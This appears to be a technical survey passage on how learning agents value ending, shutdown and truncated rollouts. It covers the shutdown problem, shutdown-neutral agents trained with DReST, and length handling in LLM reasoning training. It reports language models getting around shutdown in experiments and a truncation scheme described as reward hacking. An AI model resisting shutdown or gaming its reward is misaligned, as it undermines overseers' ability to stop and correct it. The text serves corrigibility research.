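The recursive agent switches to action 2 because subtracting c from each reward lowers the value of always taking action 1 by c, but lowers the value of always taking action 2 by only c/3. An agent that always takes action 2 expects to be present for only a third of the total discount weight, and the subtraction stops when the agent ends. At c = 1/2, both policies are worth 1/2. At c = 1, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the agent takes action 2 despite an even chance of ending at every step.

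The normalized agent expects every reward to arrive, and the worst-case agent assigns a reward to every gap, so for each of them the subtraction lowers the value of both actions equally and doesn't change the choice. The iterative agent's threshold of 1 applies only if it must choose one action forever. If it can mix them, it gains from taking action 2 once at the start when c exceeds 1/2. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes none of these choices, because the value of death stays 0.

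### Why negative rewards make death attractive

The same fixed zero explains two theorems by Martin and colleagues. They consider an agent that knows its environment and can take a fatal action, which is therefore worth exactly 0. They also assume that some available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would be indifferent among all its actions.

Their Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. The action with a nonzero value must then be worth more than the fatal action, which is worth 0, so the agent doesn't take the fatal one. Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Every action that might bring another percept is then worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one. Moving the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 turns death from the worst outcome into the best, even though the rewards keep the same order and spacing.

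Theorem 7 covers only a death that is certain and immediate, so it guarantees less caution than it may seem to. At c = 1 in the perilous environment, no reward is negative, yet the agent risks its existence at every step. The theorem also allows an agent to collect a large reward now and die one step later. If rewards can be either positive or negative, neither theorem applies. The agent then avoids certain death when it expects a positive total reward from continuing, and seeks it when it expects a negative total.

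Theorem 8 has no counterpart for a worst-case agent. This agent values an action with all its probability missing as if it would receive the lowest possible reward at every remaining step, and no other action can be worth less. It may accept missing probability in exchange for something else, as in the perilous environment when the rewards are 1 and 2, but it never prefers missing probability for its own sake.

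Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use the reward range as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes too capable to control. Existing tripwire proposals specify a condition that the agent must not violate, which a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would have a reason to do so instead of improving itself toward superintelligence.

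They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. Without one, the agent may look for an unsafe way to end its experience.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Theorem 8 assumes an agent that knows which actions are fatal. AIXI has to learn this, and by the survival argument in the previous section, each attempt it survives lowers its estimate that the next will work. The tripwire also depends on a modeling convention that a later engineer could change without noticing. If the engineer normalizes the model, or adds an explicit death state with the lowest reward, the agent loses its reason to end its own experience.

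### Avoiding, seeking and ignoring shutdown

Suppose an agent faces an even chance of shutdown at the next step and otherwise expects a total future reward of 10. It can give up 1 unit of reward to cancel the shutdown. A recursive agent expects 5 if it does nothing and 9 if it cancels, so it avoids shutdown. If it instead expects a future reward of −10 if it keeps running, doing nothing is worth −5 and canceling is worth −11. The agent now seeks shutdown and would give up to 5 units of reward to make it certain.

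A normalized agent ignores shutdown. It compares 10 with 9 in the first case and −10 with −11 in the second, so it never gives up reward to cancel the shutdown. It also gains nothing by giving up reward to make shutdown more likely, because normalization divides out any change in the risk. This removes any reason to resist shutdown for its own sake, but also any reason for the agent to take care of itself. Given a choice between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 1.01 with a 99.9 percent chance that the agent ends before receiving it, the agent takes the 1.01.

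A normalized agent ignores shutdown, with two exceptions. First, it will resist a shutdown that it expects to observe, for instance as an endless series of black images with zero reward, because those percepts have probabilities like any others. Second, shutdown affects its choices when the chance of being shut down depends on how well things are going. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of yielding a reward of 1 and otherwise yields 0, so its expected reward is 0.1. The agent could arrange for its operators to shut it down whenever the project fails, before it observes the failure. Only success would then remain in its predictions, and normalization would raise the predicted probability of success from 10 to 100 percent. The agent would give up almost 0.9 in reward for this arrangement, even though the project would be no more likely to succeed.

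These attitudes correspond to different ways of failing the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a leading formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An avoiding agent tries to prevent the press, and a seeking agent tries to cause it. An ignoring agent does neither, apart from the exceptions above, but it may not pursue its goals competently, because many goals require staying in operation.

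A theorem by Thornley, described by Thorstad, shows that this pattern can arise without missing probability. It assumes that an agent's preferences meet several conditions, such as transitivity, and that the agent cares about interfering with the button only for the results. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects with the button pressed.

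Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the human's request. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about catastrophe may prefer shutdown once someone asks for it. This is a reasonable objection, but it holds only if the agent can value some outcomes below shutdown. A recursive agent whose rewards are never negative values no future below shutdown, so by Theorem 7 no request can persuade it to choose certain, immediate shutdown while any other action has a positive value.

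Tests on language models suggest that the wording of a request matters. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a series of math problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. Resisting shutdown in these tests didn't require a preference for survival, since the models had been told to finish the problems.

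### Agents that learn as if nobody will interrupt them

Several research groups have tried to produce one of these attitudes on purpose. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) aim for an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

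Their solution makes interruptions part of the agent instead of part of its environment. When an operator presses the button, a separate policy temporarily takes over the agent's actions, and the learning algorithm treats those actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings plus the value of the best next action, even if the agent then does something else. A forced action therefore doesn't lower the estimates for the steps that led to it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, even if that action is forced, so the agent learns to stay away from places where people interrupt it.

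Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with an example that uses a discount factor of 0.5. One route gives a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 2, but passes through a state where an operator may force an action with a reward of 0. The other route gives 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8, and has no interruptions. If the interruptions succeed at least half the time, an agent that takes them into account values the first route at 1.75 or less and chooses the second. Q-learning still chooses the first. Sarsa does too if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

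Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act optimally, on average over time, in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI is not such an agent, because it may never learn to act optimally without extra exploration.

Q-learning here treats interruption much as a normalized agent does, and has the same weakness. Orseau and Armstrong point out that if operators interrupt an agent every night at two o'clock, it should prepare its work for the pause. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. Their guarantee also requires the button to fail sometimes at first, so that the agent can keep exploring, although the button's reliability rises toward certainty.

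*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) raises what is probably the main objection for current systems, that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy gradient methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly. The paper cites as evidence a 2017 experiment by Leike and others in a gridworld, a small grid of cells that an agent moves through. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist it. The paper adds that never rewarding an agent for avoiding shutdown doesn't guarantee that it won't avoid it in new situations.

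### Agents that want to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes the opposite attitude toward shutdown. As Thornley and colleagues describe it, designers would give an agent the goal of shutting itself down and make useful work the means to that end. Thornley and colleagues group this proposal with the one by Martin and colleagues, but the incentives differ. Negative rewards make death attractive as a side effect of how the agent adds up its rewards, so changing the reward scale can remove the attraction. An explicit goal of shutdown doesn't depend on where that scale puts zero.

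The main objection is that useful work may not be the quickest way to get shut down. Thornley and colleagues warn that such an agent might behave badly on purpose so that people turn it off. It might also do serious harm to make sure nobody can ever turn it back on. The design's safety therefore depends on how well humans control every route to shutdown, including threats.

### Agents that compare only lives of equal length

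Thornley's own proposal is to design an agent that ignores when it will be shut down but does not assume that it never will be. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. For example, it prefers whichever of two ten-step trajectories has more reward, but has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one.

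Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them. Their proposed agent chooses randomly between a short trajectory and a long one, and it still does so if the short one is made slightly better. An agent that valued the two exactly equally would instead always choose the improved one. No single utility function can represent the proposed agent's preferences. Thornley's theorem and others like it don't apply to this agent, because they all assume that an agent can rank any two options.

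In the real world, an action rarely fixes the date of shutdown, so the agent has to choose between lotteries over trajectories of different lengths. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that this pattern of preferences, together with some further conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the rule for two lotteries X and Y that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. The agent chooses X over Y if

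Σ_l u(X | l) > Σ_l u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, so the agent acts as if it couldn't affect them.

Suppose a short life is worth 2 to the agent and a long one 10, and it currently has a 10 percent chance of a long life. Resisting shutdown would raise that chance to 90 percent but reduce the value of either life by 1. Resisting raises expected utility from 2.8 to 8.2, so an agent that maximizes expected utility resists. Under Neutrality+, resisting lowers the sum of the two values from 2 + 10 = 12 to 1 + 9 = 10, so the agent does not resist.

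This is close to what a normalized agent does, but the two agents plan differently. Suppose plan A yields 4 immediately and 1 later, while plan B yields nothing immediately and 6 later, and a shutdown might come in between. The normalized agent assumes it will still be running, compares 5 with 6, and picks B. The neutral agent adds the totals with and without the early shutdown, getting 4 + 5 = 9 for A and 0 + 6 = 6 for B, and picks A. The neutral agent can therefore prepare for an early shutdown, even though it won't give anything up to prevent one.

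Neutrality+ as stated shares normalization's problem when the time of shutdown depends on success. Take the project with a 10 percent chance of yielding 1. If the length of the agent's life is independent of the result, the project is worth 0.1 given a short life and 0.1 given a long one, for a total of 0.2. If every failure leads to an early shutdown and every success to a long life, the project is worth 0 given a short life and 1 given a long one, for a total of 1. The agent would prefer the second arrangement, although the chance of success is the same in both.

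### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train the pattern with a reward function that they call DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds, and it earns less for a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it receives

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of the first four rounds. In round five, it would get 0.81 times the normal reward for another long trajectory and about 1.23 times the normal reward for a short one. An agent with a memory could simply alternate. Without one, the best it can do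 is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

In the gridworlds, the agent can delay its shutdown by stepping on a button. The experiments measure the agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of episode length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose.

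The first experiment used a simple table-based learner in one gridworld at a time. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. In a later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice prompts and tested them on new kinds of tasks.

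| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.936 | 0.900 |
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The gain in usefulness for PPO and A2C surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the training gridworlds but worse on new ones, and the researchers suspect that random choices helped the DReST agents avoid overfitting.

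These scores show that agents can learn to choose randomly how long they run, but that is not yet the behavior anyone wants from a deployed system. An agent that chooses randomly whether to press a delay button might also choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that resisting normally requires giving something up. An agent that is content to leave how long it runs to chance would defeat its own purposes if it then gave something up to change the odds.

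The language model experiments tested this. In an early version, Cullen and colleagues gave a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, a choice between influencing a human overseer and leaving oversight intact. DReST training cut the rate of influencing the overseer from 91 to 47 percent, but a model that had merely learned to choose between the two options at random would score about the same.

The later write-up has a better test, with 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each possible length. Before DReST training, the average probability of influencing shutdown was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Afterwards it was 0.30 for Qwen and 0.23 for Llama. Random answering can't explain these drops, because Qwen's probability moved past one half and Llama's moved further away from it. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most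 likely answer fell from 59 percent to under 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 percent to 0 for Llama.

A system that always takes the most likely answer would almost never interfere with its shutdown on these prompts, but one that samples its answers would still do so about a quarter of the time. Control tests suggest that only Qwen learned the intended rule, because it still favored influencing shutdown when that improved the score for each length. Llama became less likely to do so even then, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general.

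In the later write-up, the researchers acknowledge that training an agent to keep this pattern in every situation may be as hard as giving it the right goals in the first place. They expect it to be easier, because the pattern is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasted, but they haven't yet compared the two. A comment posted with the write-up also acknowledges that the pattern alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that outlive it, but argues that exact copies would be neutral too and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

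The main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Thorstad describes a gridworld where the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The neutral agent still scores as perfectly useful because the measure compares it only with other agents that had the same amount of time. Thorstad likens this to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they are jailed for it, forgetting that paying affects the chance of jail.

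Thorstad can make the loss as large as he likes by making the later coins more valuable. But the loss is limited as a share of the total, because an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths gets at least half of what the longer one offers. An agent that follows Neutrality+ has no such guarantee. In the example above, it settled for 2.8 when it could have had 8.2, and it would have given up a larger share if a long life had been less likely at the start or more valuable. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the everyday sense too, much as people who believe they can't change the date of their death can still do good work, and the team plans to test this.

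## Rollouts cut short: time limits, terminal states and unfinished answers

Thornley's team has to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Most other agents acquire a preference about this unintentionally, from what the learning algorithm does when a rollout stops.

A rollout can end by termination or truncation. In a termination, the task itself is over, for example because the robot has fallen or the player has reached the goal. In a truncation, the trainer stops the rollout while the task could have continued, usually because of a time limit. The data contain nothing from after a truncation, so the learner can count the future as zero, as if the task had ended, or use its own estimate of what would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. It can also discard the rollout. Discarding it is a form of normalization, because the finished rollouts are then used to represent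 the unfinished ones.

### Zero or an estimate

After an action that brings a reward r and leads to a state s′, a typical learner moves its estimate of the old state's value toward a target y:

y = r, if it counts the future as zero

y = r + γ v(s′), if it bootstraps

where v(s′) is its current estimate for the new state. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.99. Each state is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When a time limit stops the rollout, the first target is 1 and the second is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If one visit in a hundred ends in a cutoff and the learner counts it as zero, its estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A steady 1 percent risk of death halved the value in the same way under the first view.

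In the opening section's example, each convention assigned some reward d to the gap. Bootstrapping sets d to the reward the agent has learned to expect. Discarding the final step would also give 100 here, but only because the cutoffs are unrelated to how well the agent is doing, which is rarely true for language models.

### What agents learn from a time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argued that the right treatment of a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If a job lasts 300 steps, the value of anything after step 300 is zero, but the agent needs to know how much time it has left. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience during training, the learner should bootstrap from the estimated value of the state where the rollout was cut short.

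Their simplest comparison used a small gridworld. One corner pays 50, the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. Three Q-learning agents learned different policies:

- The standard agent counted timeouts as zero and couldn't see the clock. It headed for the nearest goal even when it had no time to get there.
- An agent that also counted timeouts as zero but could see the clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put.
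- An agent that bootstrapped at timeouts always went for the 50.

The second policy is best if the task really lasts three steps, the third is best if it doesn't, and the standard agent's policy is wrong in both cases. From cells that aren't next to a goal, a third of the standard agent's moves hit the time limit, so its estimates shrink by about a third with each step of distance. By the paper's formula, a cell five steps from the 50 goal and two steps from the 20 goal would be worth about 7 if the agent heads for the 50 and 12 if it heads for the 20. With bootstrapping, those values are about 43 and 18.

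A visible clock also changes how much risk an agent takes. In another of their tasks, a car is stuck in a queue nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. An agent that sees the clock can save overtaking for when time is short, but without the clock, its mix of staying and overtaking at a given position has to be the same however much time is left.

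Pardo and colleagues then trained simulated robots with the policy gradient algorithm PPO. A one-legged hopper earned reward for moving forward. When its input included a 300-step clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". Falling did not lower its return, because rewards after the time limit counted as zero. A hopper trained with bootstrapping and no clock learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only a few hundred. Standard PPO did significantly worse. Bootstrapping also did much better than standard PPO in a task where a ball has to push a cube to one target after another, with 50 steps per episode in training and 1,000 in testing.

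Bootstrapping depends on an accurate value estimate, v(s′). If the agent never explores what lies beyond the cutoff, that estimate is a guess, so one recommendation is to start episodes from widely varied states.

### Imitation learners that stall or quit

Counting the future as zero can distort behavior even when the episode really does end there. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in imitation learning, where the agent has an expert's demonstrations but no reward from the environment. In the adversarial version, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D. The usual algorithms gave no reward after an episode ended, which implicitly gave every ending a value of zero.

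The effect of this zero on the agent depends on the sign of the reward. The common choice −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the agent has a reason to prolong the episode. Another choice, log D, is never positive, so the agent has a reason to end the episode early. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode before it has learned to imitate the expert. These are the incentives in Martin and colleagues' theorems on reward sign, but here nobody chose the sign for its effect on when episodes end.

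Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator and the first reward function, Kostrikov and colleagues give the reward as about 0.3 for moving from 1 to 2, 0.477 for reaching the goal and nearly zero for going back. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

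Their correction adds an absorbing state to the end of every expert and agent episode, with an extra input that marks it as absorbing. The discriminator then gives this state a reward like any other. In the example, if that reward were also 0.3 per step, the expert's route would be worth about 30.2 and the detour about 29.9, because the detour reaches the absorbing state two steps later. If the expert never falls over, only the agent's episodes contain the absorbing state that follows a fall, so the discriminator learns to give it a low reward. This is the death state from Theorem 5, except that its reward comes from the demonstrations instead of a fixed value of 0.

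In one test, the researchers gave the hopper a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that copied the demonstrations directly. Good scores on such tasks can therefore come from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

In the opposite case, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly once the correction was added.

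### Predicting whether an episode continues

An agent that plans with a model also has to predict when an ending will come. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on rollouts that it imagines with the model. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Besides rewards, its model predicts a continuation flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The model learns this by logistic regression on recorded episodes. The return that trains the agent is

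R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1})

where v_t is the estimated value of the future and λ sets the balance between that estimate and the rest of the imagined rollout.

The flag multiplies everything after the current reward, so an ending has the same effect as in the recursive value function. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, a current reward of 1 and a future worth 50, a 10 percent chance of ending lowers the expected return from about 50.9 to 45.9. DreamerV3 thus applies the death reading of missing probability, although its model represents the chance of an ending explicitly instead of as a shortfall in total probability.

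DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps ahead, and at the last step it bootstraps by setting the return R equal to the value estimate v. It thus counts the future as zero after a predicted ending and uses an estimate after an arbitrary cutoff, the distinction Pardo and colleagues recommended.

DreamerV3 also avoids the survival problem that keeps AIXI from learning about its own death. When an episode ends, the trainer starts another and the record of the ending stays in the data, so the agent can learn from its previous deaths. Newer systems still train a continuation predictor, including *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which changes how the model learns to represent its observations.

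### Answers that run out of tokens

Since 2025, most of the work on this choice has been on language models. To train a model to reason, researchers let it write a long answer to a math or coding problem and reward it if a checker accepts the result. Long answers take a lot of compute, so researchers limit the number of tokens, and an answer that reaches the limit usually contains no result to check.

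Many of these projects use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) makes the connection to normalization explicit. If a cut-off answer scores zero, then for each question

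expected reward = (chance of finishing) × (accuracy among finished answers).

If 60 percent of answers finish and 70 percent of those are correct, the expected reward is 0.42. The model can raise this reward by reasoning better or by writing less. To encourage only better reasoning, a trainer can mask the cut-off answers by setting their advantage to zero, so they don't affect training. Leaving them out completely is the same as dividing by the chance of finishing.

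Suppose a group has one correct answer, one wrong answer and two that hit the limit. The three treatments that the Skywork team compared give these advantages:

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask, but keep in the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Leave out completely | +1 | −1 | 0 |

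With either kind of masking, running out of tokens is better for the model than giving a wrong answer. When the team left out cut-off answers completely, accuracy among finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell and more and more answers hit the limit. The team describes this as a form of reward hacking. It resembles how the normalized agent in the previous section arranges to be shut down whenever its project fails.

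Counting cut-off answers as failures had the opposite effect. At first, about 40 percent of answers hit the 8,000-token limit. For the first hundred steps, the model improved mainly by finishing more often, while accuracy among finished answers dropped sharply. But when the team tested the models with a 32,000-token limit, all three treatments reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Training without masking also shortened one model's average answer from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens at similar accuracy, so the team decided against masking.

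### Evidence for and against masking

In an influential earlier paper, *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that masking cut-off answers worked better than penalizing them. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters, adding one technique at a time. Their baseline gave cut-off answers the same reward as wrong ones, −1, and scored 30 percent on AIME 2024. Masking raised the score to 36 percent. They argue that punishing sound reasoning only for its length confuses the model.

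A change to the update rule then raised the score to 38, and a gradual length penalty raised it to 41. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Each score includes the effect of the earlier techniques, so the gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on the limit. Its researchers trained a smaller model in stages and compared masking with a negative reward at each stage. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30 percent of answers were too long at first, masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing was better, even when the researchers later tested both models with twice as many tokens:

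| Benchmark | Masked, 32K test | Penalized, 32K test | Masked, 64K test | Penalized, 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences in math are small. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a single AIME 2024 score, so a gap of 1.2 points could be mostly chance. The gap of about three points on the newer set of coding problems is more convincing.

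The likely reason for the pattern is that a long limit mostly cuts off unproductive answers, while a short one also cuts off many that were on the way to a correct result. Counting those as failures adds noise. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, similarly found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but did little at 20,000, where it made answers longer and mainly removed unproductive ones. The Skywork result doesn't fit, since masking brought no benefit there at 8,000 tokens even though a larger share of answers hit the limit.

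Part of the harm from penalizing truncated answers may come from how GRPO calculates advantages. *DLER* (2025) uses truncation as a length penalty. Tightening the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the average variance of rewards within a group from 0.29 to 0.4, which made the advantages less reliable. Scaling the advantages across the whole training batch instead of within each group stabilized training and restored accuracy.

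In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding models while masking only some cut-off answers. They never masked an answer that was already wrong or whose last 128 tokens repeated the 128 before them. Masking every cut-off answer made accuracy rise quickly and then fall. Partial masking was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than full masking or none. More masking also made answers grow faster toward the limit and become less varied, so masking affects exploration as well as length.

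### Agents that get stuck

In long tasks with tools, rollouts that hit the limit often show the agent repeating itself. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that discarding these rollouts also discards examples of this failure, so the agent receives no penalty for looping and loops can become more frequent. This is an observation rather than the result of a controlled comparison. The paper's own agent receives a penalty that grows with the number of steps beyond a threshold.

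*rStar2-Agent* (2025), a paper on a math agent that runs code, also reports that masking did not help and increased the share of overlong rollouts. Without masking, more than a tenth of rollouts exceeded the 8,000-token limit at several points early in training. The researchers kept the limit, and the share fell again as test scores improved.

*Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks every rollout that runs too long, takes too many turns or gives no final answer, because such rollouts made training unstable. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives a search agent −1 if it runs out of turns without submitting an answer. The agent's other rewards depend on how correct its answer is, so an unfinished search scores below a wrong answer. This is close to the third view's rule of giving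 a gap the lowest possible reward. The penalty teaches the agent to stop searching and answer, but it also encourages wild guesses.

Even without an extra penalty, an agent that scores zero for both a wrong answer and no answer loses nothing by guessing. According to the software engineering paper, its success-or-failure reward encourages the agent to submit a fix "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely.

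### Current practice

There is no standard way to treat cut-off answers. Many projects still count them as failures, even though this pushes the model toward shorter answers. In *PAEC* (2026), for example, about a tenth of answers exceeded a 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the model adapted. Several teams begin with a short limit and raise it later. In the AceReason experiments, a first stage at 8,000 tokens lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. The model then reached 56.7 in the next stage, compared with 51.8 for a model that had skipped the first.

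Another option is to make the model answer before it reaches the limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes interruptions, which add a phrase such as "Okay, time is up" to the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. The model can then give a final answer for the trainer to grade. Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V used interruptions, while Kimi, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 used length penalties. Replacing interruptions with a length penalty in a large training run brought no improvement.

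Agents on long tasks no longer have to end a rollout at the context limit. *RECAP* (2026) describes agents that summarize their context whenever it exceeds a fixed budget and continue from the summary. A poor summary can lose something the agent needs later. Recent systems typically train summarization only on whether the task finally succeeds, but *RECAP* adds a separate training signal for the effect of each summary.

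## Situations the model has not learned: avoid, explore or ask

A designer can end rollouts when they reach a situation the model has not learned, whereas a time limit usually ends them at a point unrelated to what it has learned. A neural network's predicted probabilities still add up to one in such situations, so the designer has to reserve probability for them deliberately. One way is to decide which state-action pairs the data cover and send every other pair to a single "unknown" state that the agent never leaves. The reserved probability is then the chance that a plan ends in this state. The data don't show what the state is worth, so the designer has to choose its value.

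Suppose a delivery robot can earn between 0 and 10 on a trip and has three routes. It earns 4 if it takes the main road. The side road is equally likely to lead to a known shortcut worth 6 or to a street the robot has never mapped. The third route crosses a field where the robot has never been.

| Value of the unknown | Main road | Side road | Field | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Main road |
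| Average, 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | Side road |
| Highest, 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 | Field |

The robot's map and data are the same in every row. It leaves the main road when the unknown is worth more than 2 and heads for the field when the unknown is worth more than 6.

### Valuing the unknown at the highest reward

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave the optimistic choice its best-known form. Their algorithm also covers games against an opponent, but with a single agent it works like this:

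1. Start with a model that contains the real states and one fictitious state. Assume that every action pays the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to the fictitious state, where every action pays Rmax forever. Mark every state-action pair as unknown.
2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps and follow it until the T steps are over or a pair becomes known.
3. Record the reward the first time the agent tries a pair, and record every state the pair leads to.
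4. When a pair has enough records, mark it as known and replace its jump to the fictitious state with the observed frequencies. Then plan again.

The agent always follows the plan that looks best. Its model assigns untried actions a reward of Rmax, so the agent tries them without a separate decision to explore.

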